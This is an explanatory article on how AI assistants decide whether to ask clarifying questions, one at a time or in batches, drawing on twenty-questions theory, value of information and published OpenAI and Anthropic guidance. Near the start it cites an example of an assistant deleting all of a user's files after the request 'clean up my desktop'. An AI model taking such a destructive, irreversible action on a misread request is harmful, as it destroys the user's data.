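# One clarifying question at a time or several at once: how an AI assistant should ask, and when it should stop

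## The choice an assistant faces when a request is unclear

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks its user before acting, either to settle what a request means or to get a fact that the request left out. The assistants discussed here are built on large language models. They answer in conversation, and many can also act on the user's behalf, for instance by editing files, sending email or running code. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example of a request that called for such a question, in which the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

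OpenAI lists the case under "misaligned goals", the risk that an assistant pursues the wrong objective, in this instance because it misunderstood the task. It lists mistakes in carrying out a correctly understood task separately, under "execution errors". An assistant that misunderstands a request can delete files the user wanted to keep, however skilled it is at carrying out tasks.

The obvious remedy for an unclear request is to ask the user for clarification. The assistant then has to decide what to ask, how many questions to ask at a time, and when the user would rather it just did the job.

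### The desktop in numbers

Suppose the desktop holds some strays, such as old downloads, screenshots and duplicates, and some working files that the user will keep. A good clean-up depends on two facts. Fact D is whether the assistant may delete the strays. Fact L is the layout the user wants for the files that stay, either by date or by project.

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured, and were chosen to make the arithmetic easy to check. Say there is a probability of 0.9 that the assistant may delete the strays. If it deletes them with the user's permission, the loss is 0. If it deletes them and the user needed them, the loss is 100. A more cautious option is to move the strays into an archive folder. The loss is then 2 if the user wanted them gone, because the clutter still exists and somebody has to delete the folder, and 0 if the user wanted them kept. The assistant has no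 information about fact L, so the odds are even, and the wrong layout is a loss of 1. The unit is arbitrary and represents the annoyance of a desktop sorted the wrong way.

A *reading* is one possible version of what the user wants, consistent with everything the user has said so far. Here, two facts with two possible values each give four readings. The assistant's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the remaining readings. If D and L are independent, it assigns 0.45 to each of the two readings in which deletion is fine and 0.05 to each of the two in which it is not.

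A *plan* is a course of action the assistant could commit to. There are also four plans, each combining delete or archive with date or project. The *loss* of a plan is how much worse it turns out than the best plan for the true reading. The table gives the loss of every plan under every reading. The last column gives the average loss the assistant should expect if it commits to a plan without asking, with each loss weighted by the probability of its reading.

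| Plan | May delete, by date (0.45) | May delete, by project (0.45) | Must keep, by date (0.05) | Must keep, by project (0.05) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, sort by date | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 10.5 |
| Delete, sort by project | 1 | 0 | 101 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Archive, sort by date | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Archive, sort by project | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 |

The odds are nine to one that deletion is fine, but deleting still has more than four times the expected loss of archiving. With these losses, deleting becomes the better plan only when the probability of permission exceeds 100/102, or about 98 per cent. The advice to "act on your best guess" is therefore ambiguous. An assistant that acts on the most likely reading will delete the files, while one that minimises expected loss will archive them. Acting on a best guess should mean the second policy, which is the sensible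 one.

### Two ways of being unclear

"Clean up" can mean getting rid of a mess or putting things in order. A request is *ambiguous* when its words have more than one possible meaning. A request is *underspecified* when it lacks a fact needed to determine the right result, even if its words are clear. Fact L is an example of underspecification, because the assistant cannot work out from the phrase "clean up" whether this user thinks in dates or in projects.

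Fact D can involve both kinds of unclarity. It begins as an ambiguity, but a user who plainly meant "throw the junk away" may have forgotten that a scanned contract is among the old downloads, and then the problem is a missing fact. The arithmetic is the same either way, because both kinds produce a list of possible readings with probabilities attached, but they tend to be resolved differently. Context can often settle an ambiguity, for example if the same user said "clean up" last month and was happy with the outcome. A missing fact may be somewhere the assistant can look. If half the working files are already in folders named after projects, fact L is close to settled and the assistant doesn't need to ask about it.

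When looking does not help, the assistant has to ask the user, which takes some of their attention. A *turn* is one message from the assistant and the user's reply. In *sequential questioning*, the assistant asks one question per turn and chooses each based on the answers so far. For example, it might ask whether it may delete the strays, read the reply, and then ask about layout. A *batch* is a set of questions that the assistant chooses before seeing any answers and sends in a single turn, such as one message asking about both deletion and layout.

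Asking several questions at once saves the user a round trip, but replies often contain more than the question asked for, which can make the other questions unnecessary. A user who answers the first question with "bin the strays, but leave the rest exactly where it is" has also answered the question about layout. An assistant asking one question at a time would not have asked about layout at all.

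### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

Two of the largest developers have published rules on this, and the rules differ a good deal.

In the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user intends, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". It doesn't specify how many questions to ask or in what order. This guidance appears in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model. In defining a tool, which is a program the assistant can call, OpenAI also notes that some tool calls have effects that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and asks for extra care with those. Together, the two passages describe fairly well the situation in which a plan depends on an assumption about the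 user and the damage is permanent if that assumption is false.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, records that the first version of the document, from 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". "When necessary" sounds a little stricter than "as appropriate", but two words are too little to support much of a conclusion, and both phrases leave the judgement to the model. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Any published rule of this sort is evidence of what a company wants, but only weak evidence of what its assistant does.

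Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, gives a more definite rule for conversation in its system prompt, the text it places before every conversation in its web and mobile apps. The newest dated wording is the 9 November 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page that gives the prompt in English. Under this wording, Claude does not always ask questions, but when it does it "avoids more than one per response", and it "tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification".

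Elsewhere in the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to follow that order when someone wants help deciding how to vote but has said nothing about their views. Claude is to give a short neutral rundown first and then ask what matters most to them.

Anthropic departs from its own pattern in one case. If a person says that an over-the-counter medicine is for a child but gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude is to ask for both. The stated reason is that the dose depends on weight and product, and a small error can do real harm to an infant or toddler. By the definitions above, "how old is she and what does she weigh?" is a batch because it asks for two facts before seeing either, though one could argue that it is a single question. Claude also asks it before attempting an answer. Anthropic added this passage between July and the end of October 2026, and it looks very much like an example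 of fact D, where a wrong guess would be far worse than taking a moment of the user's time.

### How Anthropic's rule has changed

The one-question limit predates the current models. In its autumn 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic told Claude to try to avoid "overwhelming the person with more than one question per response". Anthropic was worried about burdening the reader, and did not claim that single questions gather better information. The instruction applied only to "general conversation", a restriction Anthropic has since removed from the sentence.

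In April 2026 Anthropic changed its instructions to Claude further in favour of acting rather than asking. The programmer Simon Willison compared the published prompts line by line for *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) and found a new section in the later one, labelled "acting_vs_clarifying". Anthropic wrote there that when a request leaves minor details open, the person usually wants "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask at the outset only if the request is "genuinely unanswerable without the missing information", such as when it refers to a missing attachment. If Claude could settle the matter with a tool, for example by searching or checking a calendar, it should do that before asking the person. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) contains the new section alongside the older sentence about one question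 per response.

The desktop example reveals a gap in that section. Fact L is a minor detail, so Claude should pick a layout and proceed. The missing attachment is the opposite extreme, where no attempt is possible. Fact D falls between the two. It is important, but the request is answerable without it, in the sense that an assistant can delete the files without knowing whether it should. On a literal reading, Claude would not be allowed to ask about deletion up front. It could still avoid a wrong deletion by archiving the files, but nothing in the wording about minor details and unanswerable requests tells it to do so.

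The section is absent from the Opus 4.8 prompt of 28 May 2026, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) (the Russian edition). That prompt keeps the one-question sentence in a shorter form, along with the preference for looking things up. If the user mentions "my team" or "my location" and Claude has no value for it, Claude is to search for a tool that might provide it before asking. By 9 November 2026 Anthropic had removed the section from the Opus 4.7 prompt as well.

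Neither prompt includes a reason for the change. Willison guessed that a different passage was removed in April because the new model no longer misbehaved in the way the passage was meant to prevent. That explanation fits less well here, because Anthropic wrote this instruction for a model's launch and later removed it from the same model's prompt. It seems more likely that Anthropic cut the instruction to shorten the prompt, since the later prompts are shorter in many places and the surviving sentence already has Claude try an ambiguous query before asking. The April change therefore affected emphasis more than direction, as Anthropic's chat prompts have favoured an attempt before a question since at least 2025.

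### Several questions at once, in a different setting

Developers who build on Anthropic's coding agent, a version of Claude that reads and changes files over many steps, can let it ask users questions through a function called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's undated documentation, each call can contain one to four questions, with two to four options for each. Claude writes the questions and options, the developer's application shows them to the user, and work stops until the answers come back, indefinitely if necessary. The application can let the user select several options, or type their own answer if none fits.

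Such questions are especially common in "plan mode", where Claude explores the existing code and gathers requirements before proposing changes. In Anthropic's example, a user wants help choosing the technology for a mobile app. Claude might ask whether the app should be native or cross-platform, what the user prefers for the server side, and which devices the app has to run on. Subagents, the helper processes that the main agent can start, do not have the tool, so they cannot use it to ask the user about an unclear instruction.

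The same documentation distinguishes clarifying questions from requests for permission. When Claude wants to delete a file or run a command that no earlier setting has approved, the application can ask the user to allow it, refuse it or suggest something else. On the desktop, fact D might never need a clarifying question, because the attempt to delete would trigger a request for permission and AskUserQuestion would only have to cover the layout. Users lose that protection if they approve deletions in advance, as people tired of approving requests may well do.

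The two Anthropic rules do not contradict each other, because they cover different settings. Anthropic explains in *System prompts*, the index page for its chat prompts, that updates to these prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the interface that developers use. The consequences of a wrong guess also differ. In a chat, the user usually loses a minute reading a wrong first attempt and can correct it in the next message. A coding agent may work for a long time on a false assumption and leave changes throughout a project, so a short form at the start takes little time by comparison. This explanation is an inference from how the products work, since Anthropic does not say why the limits differ.

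The public record is also incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic does not publish the system prompts of Claude Code, its coding product. The published text also omits the descriptions of the chat app's tools, and when Willison had Claude list those tools in April, one was named "ask_user_input_v0". Claude may therefore have unpublished instructions about asking questions, in addition to the cap of one question per response.

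### Three courses

Whatever rule its makers have written, the assistant organizing the desktop has three options. It can ask one question and wait, keeping the option of asking another afterwards. It must then choose between asking about layout, which would remove more uncertainty, and asking about deletion, which would guard against the more serious mistake. It can ask several questions at once and learn both facts from a single reply, but it must then choose the second question before hearing the answer to the first. Or it can act now, which on these numbers means archiving the strays, choosing at random whether to sort the rest by date or by project, telling the user where everything went, and accepting an expected loss of 2.3.

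## The case for one question at a time: halving the possibilities

The argument for asking one question and waiting comes from the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of something and the others try to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Good players start broad, because "is it alive?" rules out far more possibilities than "is it a horse?", and they choose each question based on the answers so far. An assistant with an unclear request is doing much the same thing, except that it is trying to identify what the user meant rather than an object.

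Suppose there are n equally likely readings. A yes-or-no question sorts them by answer into two groups, and the user's reply eliminates one. The larger group contains at least half the readings, so the assistant can never count on eliminating more than half. With even splits, n/2 readings are left after one question, n/4 after two, and n/2ᵏ after k. To get down to a single reading, 2ᵏ must be at least n, so k must be at least log₂ n, the number of halvings that take n down to 1. Four readings take two questions, a thousand take ten, and 1,048,576 take twenty.

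Better questions cannot overcome this limit. A series of k yes-or-no answers has only 2ᵏ possible outcomes, and the assistant cannot distinguish two readings that would produce the same series.

### Entropy and information gain

The readings of a real request are rarely equally likely. *Entropy*, a quantity from information theory, measures the uncertainty in a belief when the probabilities differ:

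H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

The sum is over the remaining readings, p is each reading's probability, and entropy is measured in bits. A reading with a probability of 1/8 takes log₂(8) = 3 halvings to isolate. Entropy, the average of log₂(1/p) weighted by probability, is therefore roughly the number of halvings the assistant should expect to need. If n readings are equally likely, the formula gives log₂ n, as before.

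On the desktop, the layout is equally likely to be by date or by project, so its entropy is exactly 1 bit. The odds on whether the assistant may delete the strays are nine to one, and the entropy is only 0.47 bits because the assistant can already guess the answer. The two facts are independent, so their entropies add up to 1.47 bits.

The *information gain* of a question is the expected fall in entropy from hearing the answer:

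gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

When the reading fully determines the user's reply, the gain equals the entropy of the reply. A question with a 50 per cent chance of a yes gains 1 bit on average, the most any yes-or-no question can gain. The gain falls to 0.88 bits at 70 per cent, 0.47 at 90 per cent and 0.08 at 99 per cent. The most informative question is therefore the one whose answer the assistant is least able to predict. Entropy doesn't account for losses, so by this measure the assistant should ask about the layout before it asks about deletion, even though a wrong layout carries a loss of 1 and a wrong deletion a loss of 100.

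### Unequal odds

Suppose the user asks the assistant to open "the budget", and four files on the desktop fit that description. The user edited this year's budget yesterday, so the probability that they mean that one is 1/2. The probability is 1/4 for last year's and 1/8 for each of the two older ones.

The assistant asks one question at a time, starting with "this year's?", and half the time it needs no other. If the answer is no, it asks about last year's. If that is wrong too, it asks about one of the two old ones, and either answer settles it. The average number of questions is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75. The entropy of this belief is also 1.75 bits, so no strategy of yes-or-no questions can have a lower average.

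A batch needs two yes-or-no questions to separate four files, because one question has only two possible answers. The assistant has to write the second question without knowing whether the answer to the first will make it unnecessary. Asking one question at a time therefore saves a quarter of a question on average. But one user in four has to answer three questions, and the exchange takes an average of 1.75 turns instead of one.

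Huffman's algorithm, a method from data compression, finds the best order of questions for any set of probabilities. It joins the two least likely readings into a group, treats the group as a single reading with their combined probability, and repeats this until everything is in one group. Each join becomes a question, and the asker works back from the last join to the first. The average number of questions is at least H and less than H + 1, a classical result given in *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016). The average equals H exactly when every probability is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or another power of one half, as with the budgets.

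For the desktop clean-up, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, the algorithm starts with a combined question: "Shall I delete the strays and sort the rest by date?" If the user says no, it asks about deleting and sorting by project, and only then about archiving. This takes 1.65 questions on average, compared with 2 when asking about deletion and layout separately. A separate question about deletion gains only 0.47 bits, and combining it with layout avoids some of that waste. Real users would probably need even fewer questions, since someone who objects to half of a proposal usually says which half.

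A careful assistant may also want the user to confirm the final reading before it acts, even when only one is left. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) shows that the average number of questions still lies between H and H + 1 when this confirmation is required. For the budgets, confirmation adds a fourth question only when the file is the last one on the list, which raises the average from 1.75 to 1.875.

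### Splitting as evenly as possible

Huffman's algorithm allows questions about any group of readings, including groups that nobody could describe in a sentence. Dagan and colleagues looked for simpler questions that do nearly as well. If the readings have a natural order, such as dates or file sizes, an asker can average at most H + 1 questions using only "is it this one?" and "is it before this one?" Their method asks about the most likely reading if its probability is above 0.3, and otherwise asks the before-or-after question that splits the probability most evenly.

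Often the assistant has only a fixed set of sensible questions to choose from. Finding the best order for them is then NP-complete, which means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. The usual substitute is a *greedy* rule, which picks the best next question without planning further ahead. For yes-or-no questions, the assistant asks the one whose probability of a yes is nearest to one half, updates its belief based on the answer, and chooses again.

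How much does this shortcut cost? Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, answered the question for active learning, in which a program chooses examples for a person to label. The hypotheses the program is trying to tell apart correspond to readings, and the labels correspond to answers. Dasgupta proved that if the best possible strategy needs Q questions on average, the greedy rule needs at most

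4 × Q × ln(1/p_min)

where p_min is the probability of the least likely reading. With a thousand equally likely readings, the multiplier is about 28. That is a very loose promise, since it would permit 280 questions where ten might do. The attraction is that the multiplier grows so slowly: a million readings only double it.

The greedy rule does very badly in some cases. Dasgupta describes a family of problems with 2n + 1 possibilities in which the best strategy averages fewer than three questions and the greedy one averages at least n/2. With n = 20, there are 41 possibilities, and the greedy strategy averages at least ten questions. It does badly because it doesn't account for how one answer affects the usefulness of the next question. A lopsided question can be worth asking first if it leads to a group of readings that later questions can separate quickly.

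*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives conditions under which the same rule is close to the log₂ n limit even in the worst case. Roughly, the asker needs a mix of questions for which each reading implies about as many yeses as noes. Any two questions must also be linked by a chain of questions in which each step changes the answer for only a few readings. In the most favourable example, Nowak's formula guarantees an answer within 18 questions for a thousand readings, where the minimum is ten.

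Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, showed that greedy choices have a performance guarantee if the expected benefit of a question never rises as more answers come in. Questions meet this condition when their benefit is measured by the probability of the readings that the answer eliminates. They originally claimed a logarithmic guarantee like Dasgupta's for a wide class of problems, but the proof contained an error. The corrected bound is (ln(1/p_min) + 1)², or about 63 for a thousand equally likely readings.

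Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, then proved a guarantee with a single logarithm, but it also depends on how many questions are available. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, removed that dependence under a slightly narrower definition. Their multiplier for the thousand readings is about 32, and they show that for the general problem nobody can improve on it by more than a constant factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also prove that the greedy rule does reasonably well on the square of the number of questions asked, a measure that penalises the occasional very long series of questions. In their tests on real data, the rule was much closer to the best possible than the guarantee requires.

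The error matters little for an assistant questioning a user, because Dasgupta's theorem already covers yes-or-no questions with truthful answers and doesn't rest on the faulty proof. An assistant that always asks the most evenly balanced question will usually do well if its probabilities are reasonably accurate.

### What halving does not prove

The halving argument does not yet show that the assistant should wait for one answer before asking the next question. Suppose the user might also want the Downloads folder cleaned up, and suppose, for simplicity, that the questions about deletion, layout and the Downloads folder each have two equally likely answers. There are then eight equally likely readings, and the halving argument calls for three questions. But the assistant could ask all three in one message and identify the right reading just as surely.

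The same is true for any list of readings, if the assistant can ask any question. It can number eight readings from 0 to 7, write the numbers in binary as 000 to 111, and ask whether each digit of the intended reading's number is a 1. None of these questions depends on the answer to another, so it can ask all three at once. For n readings, log₂ n such questions (rounded up to a whole number) are enough, and no sequential strategy can guarantee fewer in the worst case. When n is not a power of two, sequential questioning saves a fraction of a question on average, which is a small gain for several extra turns. Halving is therefore a reason to ask well-balanced questions, but asking them one at a time needs a different justification.

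Unequal odds are one such reason, and the saving can be much larger than it was for the four budgets. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that the user wants something done the usual way, and 127 unusual ways share the remaining 0.1 equally. A batch must distinguish all 128 possibilities, which takes seven yes-or-no questions. An assistant that asks one question at a time can start with "the usual?" and needs at most seven more the one time in ten that the answer is no, so it asks at most 1.7 questions on average.

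Asking one question at a time also helps because people can sensibly answer only some kinds of question. Imagine a thousand old downloads in date order. The user wants to keep everything after some date but can't say when, so the assistant has to ask about individual files: "do you still need this one?" If it starts in the middle and keeps halving, it finds the cut-off in ten questions. A batch that is certain to find it must include all thousand files, because the cut-off could fall next to any of them. Golovin and Krause prove that, in this kind of problem with n items, even an asker who may stop partway through a list fixed in advance needs at least n/8 questions on average, which is 125 here. In principle, questions about groups of files could each remove as much uncertainty as a halving question, and ten of them would find the cut-off in a single batch, but the user would have to answer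 questions such as "is your cut-off among files 1 to 125, 251 to 375, 501 to 625 or 751 to 875?"

Even with limited questions, waiting for each answer before asking the next does not always help. If there are thirty unrelated files and the user needs at most one of them, the assistant learns almost nothing about the others from a no about one file. To be sure that the user needs none, it has to ask about all thirty, in any order or all at once. Dasgupta proves a similar result for problems in which a fixed number of items are exceptions, where clever ordering does not help much. With the thirty files, the assistant should change the question rather than the timing, because "Which of these do you still need?" would settle the matter in one question.

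The assistant can also ask questions in several batches, choosing each batch based on the answers so far. For the thousand downloads, it could ask about 31 evenly spaced files and then about the 31 or so files in the gap where the answers change. That makes about 62 questions in two turns, compared with ten questions in ten turns or a thousand in one. Esfandiari and colleagues show that, for problems with the diminishing-benefit property, a modest number of batches can nearly match asking one question at a time. But the batch size has to vary with the answers. Always sending r questions at a time can make the result worse by a factor of roughly r/(log r)².

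### When one answer decides the next question

The most natural reason to wait is that many questions make sense only after a particular answer. The table shows a possible conversation about the strays, starting with whether to delete or keep them.

| Should I delete the strays or keep them? | Second question | Third question, after a yes | Third question, after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Only the ones older than a month? | Counting from when you last opened them? | Shall I empty the bin as well? |
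| Keep | Shall I archive them on this computer? | Inside your Documents folder? | Shall I remove the local copies after uploading them? |

Each user answers three questions and reaches one of eight outcomes. Asking everything at once would take seven questions, one from the first level, two from the second and four from the third. Four of the seven would be irrelevant to any given user. Someone who wants the strays deleted has no opinion on where to archive them, and may wonder whether the assistant has understood the request.

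The gap widens quickly with depth. A tree of k levels takes k questions if the assistant asks them one at a time, but 2ᵏ − 1 if it asks them all at once, so five levels would take 5 questions or 31. The assistant could reduce the number the user has to answer by including instructions such as "if you chose delete, go to question 2". With three levels, the user would then answer only three questions but would still have to find them among seven.

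In practice, few requests branch this evenly. The questions about deletion and layout do not branch at all, since the user's preferred layout is the same whatever happens to the strays. Asking them one at a time gains nothing unless the reply to one happens to answer the other.

### Questions with more than two answers

A limit on the number of questions is also less strict than it looks, because a question can have more than two answers. With four equally likely options, one answer carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as much as the answers to two balanced yes-or-no questions. On the desktop, the assistant could offer all four plans in a single multiple-choice question, and the user's choice would settle both facts in one turn. That answer would provide 1.47 bits rather than 2, because the four plans are not equally likely.

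Huffman's method extends to this case by joining up to four readings at a time instead of two. In *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, Filmus and Mehalel (2021) worked out how many different questions an asker must have ready to match the best strategy for every possible set of probabilities. With n readings, the number grows roughly as 1.25ⁿ for yes-or-no questions and, by their formula, roughly as 1.47ⁿ for questions with four answers. The larger number needed for four-answer questions matters less to an assistant that can write a new question for every user than to a program with a fixed menu.

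Anthropic's coding agent can show a form with up to four questions of four options each, which can distinguish 4⁴ = 256 combinations, or 8 bits. Under Anthropic's one-question rule for chat, a single four-option question could still provide 2 bits. But longer options take longer to read, and a question that combines two decisions can confuse people who had only thought about one of them.

### When the answer may be wrong

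Unlike the users considered so far, real users sometimes answer wrongly because they misread the question, reply in a hurry, or forget about the scanned contract among the old downloads. With strict halving, a single wrong answer makes the assistant permanently rule out the correct reading of the request.

Mathematicians study this problem as the Rényi–Ulam game, a version of twenty questions in which the responder may lie a limited number of times. Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed it independently. Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the responder may lie once. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that the answer is 25, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

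A counting argument shows why the questioner cannot manage with fewer. In a game of q questions, each number can produce q + 1 different series of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. No two numbers can share a series, so n × (q + 1) can be at most 2^q. For a million numbers, 24 questions are too few and 25 are enough.

One possible lie therefore adds five questions to the original twenty. The proportional increase is much larger in small problems. With two readings, the asker needs three questions instead of one, in effect asking the same thing three times and going with the majority. With four readings, as on the desktop, it needs five instead of two, and with eight it needs six instead of three. Few users would put up with five questions about the desktop to guard against one wrong answer.

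The first twenty questions in Osthus and Watkinson's strategy ask for the binary digits of the number, so the questioner could write them all in advance. Afterwards 21 candidates remain: the number that fits every answer, and the twenty numbers that contradict exactly one. The last five questions depend on the replies. The first of them asks whether the number belongs to a group made up of the candidate that fits every answer and eleven of the others. If the responder says no, then either that reply or an earlier one was the lie, so the remaining answers must be true and ordinary halving will find the number.

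Even here, asking one question at a time doesn't reduce the number of questions. Error-correcting codes, which engineers use to protect data from noise, can do the same job with 25 questions fixed in advance. But five of those questions would ask whether the user's true answers to some of the others include an odd number of yeses, and nobody can answer that about their own wishes. An assistant that has seen the replies can check the doubtful one in plain language.

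Which reply is doubtful depends on what the assistant believed beforehand. Nowak treats wrong answers as random, with each answer having a fixed chance of error below one half. The simplest defence is to repeat every question several times and take the majority answer, but this wastes questions on answers that were never in doubt. Nowak's better method lowers the probability of readings that conflict with an answer and raises the probability of the others. It never eliminates a reading outright, so later answers can restore one that a mistake had made less probable. Under the same conditions as before, the number of questions still grows only in proportion to log n.

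In the desktop example, suppose users answer the deletion question wrongly one time in twenty, and the assistant starts out 90 per cent confident that the user wants deletion. A yes raises this to 99.4 per cent, above the 98 per cent at which deleting becomes the better plan. A no lowers it only to 32 per cent, because the assistant expected a yes and a mistaken answer is fairly plausible. If users answer wrongly one time in five, a yes raises the probability only to 97.3 per cent, and the assistant should archive the files or check again before deleting them. A second yes, if independent of the first, would raise it to 99.3 per cent.

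A person's errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Golovin and Krause point out that in some problems the error is persistent, so repeating a question produces the same wrong answer every time. A user who has forgotten about the contract will say "yes, delete them" each time the assistant asks. A useful check has to add new information, such as "That includes contract-scan.pdf, from March. Delete it too?" An assistant can write that question after the user has agreed to the deletion, when it knows which answer needs checking.

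## The case for asking first about the costly mistake

An assistant that ranks questions by information gain will ask about the layout first and still not know whether it may delete the strays. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), described a different measure, which is how much the answer to a question should improve the decision. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Rao and Daumé used a version of this measure to rank clarifying questions in 2018.

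### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* of a question is the expected loss of the best plan now, minus the expected loss of the best plan once the assistant has heard the answer:

value = min E[loss now] − Σ P(answer) × min E[loss after that answer]

Each minimum is taken over the available plans. If the assistant asks nothing, its best plan for the desktop is to archive the strays and guess the layout, which has an expected loss of 2.3. Leaving clutter that the user probably wanted gone accounts for 1.8 of this, and guessing the layout accounts for the other 0.5. If it asks about the layout, it will get that right but still archive the strays, so the expected loss falls to 1.8 and the answer is worth 0.5. If it asks about deletion instead, it can delete the strays after a yes and archive them after a no. Only the 0.5 for the layout remains, so the answer is worth 1.8.

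Questions also take the user's time. Suppose each one costs 1, which makes it as annoying as a desktop sorted the wrong way.

| Ask about | Information gain | Expected loss afterwards | Value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Layout | 1 bit | 1.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Deletion | 0.47 bits | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.47 bits | 0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Asking only the most informative question leaves the user worse off than asking nothing. Asking both questions is better than asking nothing, and asking about deletion alone is better still. A single multiple-choice question offering all four plans would have a net value of 1.3 if its burden on the user were also 1, but a combined question is probably more of a burden.

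*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a rule for assistants built on language models. The assistant asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts if no question's value exceeds that burden. Before the burden is subtracted, a question's value is never negative, because the assistant can ignore the answer and carry out the plan it would have chosen without it.

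Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues compared value with information gain directly in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). Their assistant keeps a list of five guesses at what the user means, simulates the user's answers to several candidate questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. They tested it against a version that scored questions by information gain, using ambiguous factual questions and a language model playing the user. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the two versions were about equally correct. But the information-gain version, and another that kept asking until its uncertainty was low enough, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value version.

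That is decent evidence that using information gain leads to unnecessary questions. It is weaker evidence about costly mistakes, because the researchers scored every answer between 0 and 1, and no mistake in the test was as bad as losing an important file.

### Rare mistakes and severe ones

The value of the deletion question depends on q, the probability that the user must keep the strays. Leaving the layout aside, the expected loss is 2 × (1 − q) from archiving and 100 × q from deleting. Without asking, the assistant would choose the option with the smaller expected loss. A truthful answer would reduce that loss to zero, so the value of the question equals the smaller expected loss.

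| Probability that the strays must be kept | Uncertainty | Best plan without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | Delete | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | Delete | 1.00 |
| 1.96% | 0.14 bits | Either | 1.96 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | Archive | 1.80 |
| 50% | 1 bit | Archive | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | Archive | 0.20 |

The value of asking peaks at 1.96 when q is just under 2 per cent, where the best plan changes from deleting to archiving. At that point the assistant is already 98 per cent sure of the answer, so if it considered only entropy, it would find the question barely worth asking.

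The question is worth exactly the same at 1 per cent as at 50 per cent, but for different reasons. At 1 per cent, the assistant would delete if it didn't ask, and the answer occasionally prevents a disaster. At 50 per cent, it would archive if it didn't ask, and the answer lets it delete the clutter half the time.

A more severe mistake does not always make the question more valuable. When a deletion has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the assistant is already archiving, so raising the loss from a wrong deletion from 100 to 1,000 leaves the value of asking at 1.8. When the chance is 1 per cent, the same increase makes archiving the better plan and raises the value of asking from 1.0 to 1.98.

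The question is worth much more when the assistant has no low-loss way to avoid the mistake. Suppose it could not archive the strays, and leaving them on the desktop was a loss of 20 to a user who wanted them gone. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the user wanted to keep them, deleting them would have an expected loss of 10, against 18 for leaving them. Deleting would then be the better plan, and the question about deletion would be worth 10.

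### Questions that separate plans

An assistant does not need to know exactly what the user wants when several interpretations lead to the same plan. Suppose a user deletes downloads once they reach a certain age, and eight age limits are equally likely: one, two, three, six, nine, twelve or twenty-four months, or never. Finding the exact limit takes three yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities. But if all the downloads to be sorted are six weeks old, the assistant should delete them if the limit is one month and keep them otherwise. It can choose between those two plans by asking one question, "Can I delete things that are six weeks old?"

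That question has only a 1/8 chance of getting a yes, so asking it gains just 0.54 bits on average. Asking whether the limit is longer than six months gains a full bit, but half the time the answer still won't determine whether the assistant should delete the strays.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows how large this difference can become. In desktop terms, suppose the user needs exactly one of a thousand old files, each equally likely, and every file except a scanned contract has a backup. The assistant can safely delete everything unless the needed file is the contract, so one question about the contract is enough. If it can ask about only one file at a time, the halving rule rates all thousand questions equally, and the assistant may then need about 500 questions on average to find the right file.

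In their alternative, the assistant draws a line between every two readings that call for different plans. The weight of a line is the product of the two readings' probabilities, and an answer cuts the line if it rules out either reading. The assistant asks the question that it expects to cut the most weight, and it can act once no lines are left. Golovin and colleagues claimed that the average number of questions this takes is at most 2 × ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the best possible average, where p_min is the probability of the least likely reading. For a thousand equally likely readings, that is about 15 times. The bound comes from the Golovin and Krause theorem whose proof contained an error, so it is safer to treat it as a rough indication.

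In the desktop case, the method treats a wrong plan with a loss of 1 the same as one with a loss of 100. All four readings have different best plans, so it must separate them all, and it asks about the layout first because that question cuts more weight.

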